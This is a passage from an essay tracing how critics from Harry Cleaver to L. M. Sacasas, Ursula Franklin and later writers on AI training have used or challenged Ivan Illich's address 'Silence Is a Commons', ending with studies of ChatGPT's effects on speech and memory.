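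Illich's view of the telephone counts against the argument that he held a single standard throughout and approved of devices that help people to meet. In 1973 he praised the telephone for letting people quarrel or declare their love at a distance, with no suggestion that they ought to be in the same room. In 1987 he said that a society of telephone users produces something that people "still" call trust, towards those they can speak to but never face. His concern had shifted from who controls a conversation to whether the speakers are bodily present, and the Tokyo address falls somewhere in the middle of that change.

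The ability to answer back also does not resolve Illich's complaint that people have to communicate on the machine's terms. An applicant can reply through an online form, but if the office has closed its counter, she has to use the form. His complaint depends more on whether people can still manage without the device than on whether messages travel both ways.

### Industrialism or capitalism?

Marxists had a different objection, that Illich blamed machines for what capitalists did with them. Cleaver made this case in detail and with some sympathy in *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, a set of notes on *Tools for Conviviality* dated August 1987. He belonged to the autonomist school of Marxism, which looks for the source of social change in what workers do for themselves, outside parties and states. He agreed with Illich about alienating work, growth for its own sake and the failures of Soviet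 planning, but thought Illich had misidentified the cause.

Illich usually replied to Marxists that public ownership changes little. Cleaver answered that this reply works only against Marxists who define capitalism by ownership. Cleaver defined it as a system that imposes endless work on people, whoever owns the factory, so he counted the Soviet Union as capitalist too. Industry is only one form of this system. Sharecroppers in the American South after the Civil War used simple tools, so removing harmful machines would not have freed them from the debt that forced them to work long and hard for someone else.

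Cleaver also accused Illich of "technology fetishism", which means treating a machine as the cause of effects that come from relations between people. Illich wrote as if an experiment in making machines work for people had failed, but Cleaver argued that no capitalist had ever tried it, because employers brought in machines to control workers who might strike or talk back. He also thought a machine's harm could change with the way people organised its use. The car would become a different social institution, for example, if a city kept cars out of its centre and lent them from a common pool for journeys elsewhere.

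The address is less open to this charge than the book. Enclosure needed no new machine, since the same sheep could graze on the same grass after the villagers had lost the right to keep them there. Illich accepted that the loss of the commons accompanied the rise of capitalism, but he denied that capitalism fully explained it, and he counted officials and professionals among those who gained. If capitalism is defined as broadly as Cleaver wanted, part of the disagreement is about the word and the rest is about the remedy. Cleaver expected that people freed from imposed work would sort good technologies from bad by experience. Illich thought some tools do damage even when a workers' commune owns them, since a loudspeaker, for example, is just as loud under any owner.

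Cleaver's complaint does apply to the story of Brač. Illich said that the loudspeaker arrived on a boat, but he never said who ordered it, who paid for it or what they wanted to announce. A Marxist would have asked those questions before blaming the loudspeaker.

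## How have later critics of digital technology used it?

Most writers who have used the address since Illich's death have applied one part of it, such as the definition of a commons or the story of the loudspeaker, to a technology he never discussed. A few others reached similar ideas independently.

### The commons movement

David Bollier, an American writer, belongs to the commons movement, a loose international network of people who want to manage shared things outside both the market and the state. He recommended Illich's address to his readers when Disney was experimenting with road grooves that made car tyres hum a tune, which he saw as a new kind of loudspeaker. He discussed the address again in a talk that Resilience published as *Ivan Illich and the contemporary commons movement* (2013), given at a conference on Illich in Oakland. He quoted the definition of a commons and the Brač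 story. His own examples of living commons included community forests in Nepal, the Linux operating system and Wikipedia, and he praised the internet as a place where people create new ones.

Bollier told his audience that a commons is a resource plus a community and its rules for managing the resource. For Illich, a pasture stopped being a commons once people saw it as a resource. If villagers turned their shared wood into a timber cooperative, elected the managers and divided the profits fairly, Bollier could still call the wood a commons, while Illich would see a resource, however fairly it was run. Bollier's definition fits Ostrom's evidence better, and it allows people to found a commons on purpose, as the first Wikipedia editors did. But it gives no reason to object to a computer system that a community owns and runs well, and Illich meant his argument to cover that case too.

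In *Tragedy of the Common Good* (2021), Joseph Keegin, an editor at the American magazine *Athwart*, argued that airport lounges, mindfulness workshops and meditation retreats now sell people the quiet that television screens and advertising took from them. Illich had also noticed that the rich could buy quiet, but he hoped to defend the commons that remained, whereas Keegin thought it was too late. Keegin wrote that people who have grown up without silence struggle to explain why it matters, just as peasants born after enclosure could no longer imagine living from the common. He doubted that government could restore what it had helped to destroy, and wanted it to help people win back some time and space and then leave them alone.

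### Silence on a network

In *Silence, delirium, lies?* (2013), the media scholar Caroline Bassett tried to extend Illich's argument to computer networks, where people can answer back. She suggested that social media let everyone speak, but in streams so personalised that there is no common place where people are likely to hear one another. She proposed saying less in response. Social media companies make money from records of what their users say, so people who stay quiet together give them nothing to sell.

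This silence works like a strike, whereas Illich wanted to protect the silence that lets a voice carry. Bassett also wrote that Illich thought having a voice was "necessary for the emergence of persons", but he said that about silence, which he thought machines were taking away from people. She also suggested using metaphor and nonsense speech, because social media companies wanted plain data that their software could sort. That advice has dated badly, since language models can now process metaphor well. Peter Fleming made a similar case for silence as a strike in *Common as silence*, drawing on Marx, Baudrillard and Foucault. His examples were the London rioters of 2011 and the Occupy protesters, who would not give the authorities a list of demands.

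L. M. Sacasas, an American technology writer with a newsletter called *The Convivial Society*, has used the address more than anyone else discussed here. In a podcast interview, Hope in Source's *Attending to Silence* (2021), the host raised the objection that people could pass the microphone round or buy their own. Sacasas replied that this starts an arms race. Once one person has a microphone, the others need one to be heard over him, until everyone has one and nobody can be heard. His answer works well where people compete for the same listeners, as in a public argument on social media, but less well for two friends exchanging messages, because they drown out nobody.

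Sacasas also described how social media keeps people from expressing sympathy through silence. After a school shooting in Connecticut, he felt that he ought to post something on Twitter, although he had nothing to say. Someone who sits silently beside a grieving friend conveys sympathy because the friend can see him there. On social media, nobody can tell a sympathetic silence from an absence, and announcing the silence breaks it. Sacasas was drawing on Illich's early essay about silence and language learning, and his example makes the second meaning of silence in the Tokyo address much clearer than Illich did.

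Ursula Franklin, a Canadian physicist and Quaker, also treated silence as a commons. In *Silence and the Notion of the Commons*, a lecture she gave in Banff in 1993, she compared the loss of silence to the English enclosures but did not mention Illich. Her model was Quaker worship, where people wait in silence until one of them feels moved to speak. She valued silence because it lets unplanned things happen. She pointed out that a bagpipe band eventually gets tired, whereas a recording of one can play indefinitely. Her main targets were background music in lifts and shops, and a Toronto stadium that played mournful sounds when the home goalkeeper let in a goal. People had not agreed to any of this, and some of it was meant to manipulate their mood.

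Franklin's remedies were more practical than Illich's. She wanted town planners to consider silence as they did building height, and she asked for quiet rooms in public buildings and one quiet lift in each bank of lifts. She also accepted dividing a beach into quiet and noisy parts. Illich might have objected that a quiet zone protected by a by-law is a guarded resource rather than a commons, but people would still have had somewhere quiet to sit. In *a human centered sound commons* (2012), the ethnomusicologist Jeff Todd Titon named Franklin's lecture as a forerunner of his idea of a "sound commons".

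### Whether attention is a resource

Many critics of the internet have worried more about attention than noise. The philosopher Matthew Crawford writes of an "attentional commons", which advertisers enclose by putting screens wherever people cannot easily look away. Church Life Journal's *Attention and the Screen-Sick Soul* gives as examples a petrol pump that plays celebrity news and a screen above a urinal in an Indiana bar. Crawford defines silence as "the condition of not being addressed", and writes that it makes thinking possible as clean air makes breathing possible. Keegin and Sacasas both discuss him alongside Illich, but neither claims that he took the idea from "Silence Is a Commons".

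The literary scholar Alan Jacobs has used both writers' ideas. In 2014 he copied the Brač passage onto his blog as something to think and write about later. His 2016 essay on technology for *The New Atlantis* relies on *Tools for Conviviality* instead. In *the attention cottage*, he declared "our attentional commons" dead and wondered why people who posted on social media still expected fair treatment there.

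Crawford objected to companies treating attention as purchasing power they can steer, but he also wrote that "attention is a resource; a person has only so much of it". Sacasas thinks this concedes too much. He made the case in "Your Attention Is Not a Resource" (2021), a reply to a newspaper column about Michael Goldhaber. In the late 1990s Goldhaber had argued that attention would become the basis of the internet's economy because information there was abundant and attention was scarce. Sacasas answered that people who call attention scarce open the way to a competitive market in it and have already accepted that somebody may extract it. He concluded that "you and I have exactly as much attention as we need".

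That sounds false, because an hour spent on a phone is an hour not spent with one's children. Illich's oak tree helps show what he could mean, since custom kept its limited supply of acorns from being scarce. A family that never brings phones to the table has no more hours than other families, but nobody at dinner is weighing a child's story against a video. Still, such a custom protects attention only while people keep to it, and the companies that design phones have good reason to weaken it. Crawford's blunter language may be more useful for persuading a legislature to restrain those companies.

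Some historical evidence supports Sacasas. In *The Pathologies of the Attention Economy*, he drew on the art historian Jonathan Crary, who found that early research on attention served factory managers who needed workers to concentrate on repetitive tasks. By 1910 researchers had also run hundreds of laboratory studies of attention in advertising. The Friends of Attention, a group of activists and writers, argue in a manifesto excerpted by e-flux (2026) that laboratory scientists defined attention as the capacity to select something for a task. They conclude that people who win back that kind of attention will only be fitter for other tasks that machines set them. Ever Not Quite's *If Your Attention Isn't a Resource, What Is It?* (2026) takes up the question Sacasas left open.

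In *The Enclosure of the Human Psyche* (2024), Sacasas extended the comparison from attention to the whole mind. He noted that landowners justified enclosure by saying that commoners were lazy and unruly, and that unprofitable land was going to waste. He thought technology companies now treat the mind the same way, as something inefficient that needs managing and as an idle resource that could yield value. In his account, screens serve as the hedges because they control what reaches the senses, and notifications keep interrupting a mind at rest because it looks like an unused field. He saw artificial intelligence as a further stage, in which companies first gathered what people had written and said, then used it to build machines that shape how people think.

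The comparison has a weakness that Sacasas partly saw. Illich's commons lay beyond people's own thresholds, and hardly anything is further inside the threshold than a person's mind. Sacasas suggested in reply that the mind may be less private than it seems, since people become themselves through others and need a shared world to test their beliefs against. That is plausible, but it makes the relationships and the shared world the commons, rather than the mind. Crawford treats the surroundings that let people think as the commons, which is closer to Illich's address, even though Crawford calls attention a resource.

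### Language models and two complaints

In *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*, an essay for his newsletter *Footnotes2Plato*, the philosopher Matthew Segall (2026) applied Illich's address to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He argued that their makers have enclosed a "cognitive commons" by training the models on the writing and art of many generations, claiming the result as their own property and selling access to it by subscription. On this view, writers, artists, programmers and ordinary speakers discovered that they had shared a commons only when it was enclosed.

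Segall quoted the line about computers and fences as Illich's own, although an editor may have written it. He also left out its second half, about cars and streets. The omission suits his argument, which owes as much to Marx as to Illich and is largely about ownership. Cars spoiled the old streets without anyone acquiring them, so they fit that argument less well.

Williams (2026), an astronomer, made the same comparison in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* without mentioning Illich. He argued that scientific papers form a shared store that scholars build and check together, largely outside the market. AI companies have taken from this store, and from the rest of the internet, on a scale never before possible. He cited an estimate that producing the training text would be the largest cost of a major model if companies had to pay for it. The companies hope for trillions of dollars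 in revenue, while the people who wrote the text can expect a sum in the low billions, most of it from Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion with book authors. Williams called this theft, whatever the courts decide about copyright.

One complaint about AI training is that the wrong people profit from it. Illich heard the same complaint about the English enclosures from his European students and thought it was incomplete. He would object to treating human speech as raw material at all. If an AI company paid a fair fee to everyone whose words it used, that would satisfy people who object to the profits. But it might make things worse from Illich's point of view, because people who earn a little from every sentence have a reason to treat conversation as production.

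People who object to the profits usually want payment or shared ownership. Segall cites Jai Vipra's 2024 proposal for a "data rent", modelled on the rent landowners receive. Williams describes another model, the free-software licence, which lets anyone use and change a program but requires them to license any new version on the same terms. Someone who shares Illich's complaint would want limits on use instead. A town might, for example, keep chatbots out of its primary schools or require every public office to keep a staffed counter. Sacasas adds that individuals should not wait for such decisions. In an earlier issue of *The Convivial Society*, he argued for personally resisting harmful tools, if only to reduce the damage nearby. Payment and limits on use can also conflict. If authors earned rent each time somebody used a model, they would lose money whenever a community decided to use it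 less.

A problem with the comparison to enclosure is that everyone can still read an article after a company has trained a model on it, whereas villagers can't graze their cows on fenced-off land. Economists call goods like the article non-rivalrous, because one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Williams admitted that, on a narrow view, AI leaves the existing commons "untouched".

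Williams found the damage in the work of maintaining the commons. Volunteers who maintain free software, Wikipedia editors and scientific reviewers all have to sort good contributions from bad, and AI lets people submit far more than these volunteers, editors and reviewers can read. Wikipedia has prohibited nearly all contributions written with language models, and the preprint server arXiv has limited how much each person may submit. Williams also granted that AI gives something back, including important new mathematics. But an editor can't recover the time spent on a worthless submission, whereas an article remains available after someone copies it.

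This makes the loudspeaker a better comparison than the pasture. On Brač, a machine filled the village square with sound, though nobody took the square from the people who talked there. Illich never identified the shared space that computers would fill, but the limited time of people who read and check things is a good candidate. His remark about police also fits this case better than it fit common land, since the new machines have brought new rules and gatekeepers. Even so, Wikipedia's editors make and enforce their own rules, much as the Japanese villagers did.

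### Are people coming to depend on chatbots?

Illich's warning about dependence on machines mostly concerned people's surroundings, where changes are hard to measure. Researchers have begun to measure how this dependence affects people themselves.

Sacasas mentions an experiment by researchers at MIT and the University of California in which a chatbot's questioning made witnesses more prone to false memories. The experiment concerns suggestion more than dependence. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues came closer to Illich's subject in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, which they expanded in 2025. They studied transcripts of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, speakers abruptly began to use "delve", "meticulous" and other words typical of ChatGPT more often.

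The researchers could not tell which speakers used ChatGPT, and some of the talks may have been scripted with its help. Picking up a word is also not dependence, since people have always learned words from what they hear. The result is more relevant to Illich's history of language. Nebrija wanted to teach everyone the same Castilian, while a few companies' products may now be spreading a common vocabulary without anyone having planned it.

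Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT tested thinking more directly in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They asked 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays over three sessions while wearing caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT group's recordings also showed the weakest connections between brain regions. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and seven of them still could not quote their own work. Nine people are too few to establish a lasting effect, and weaker connections may only mean that the task was easier. All nine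 also wrote their essays unaided, so their failure to remember a sentence does not show that they had become unable to write one.
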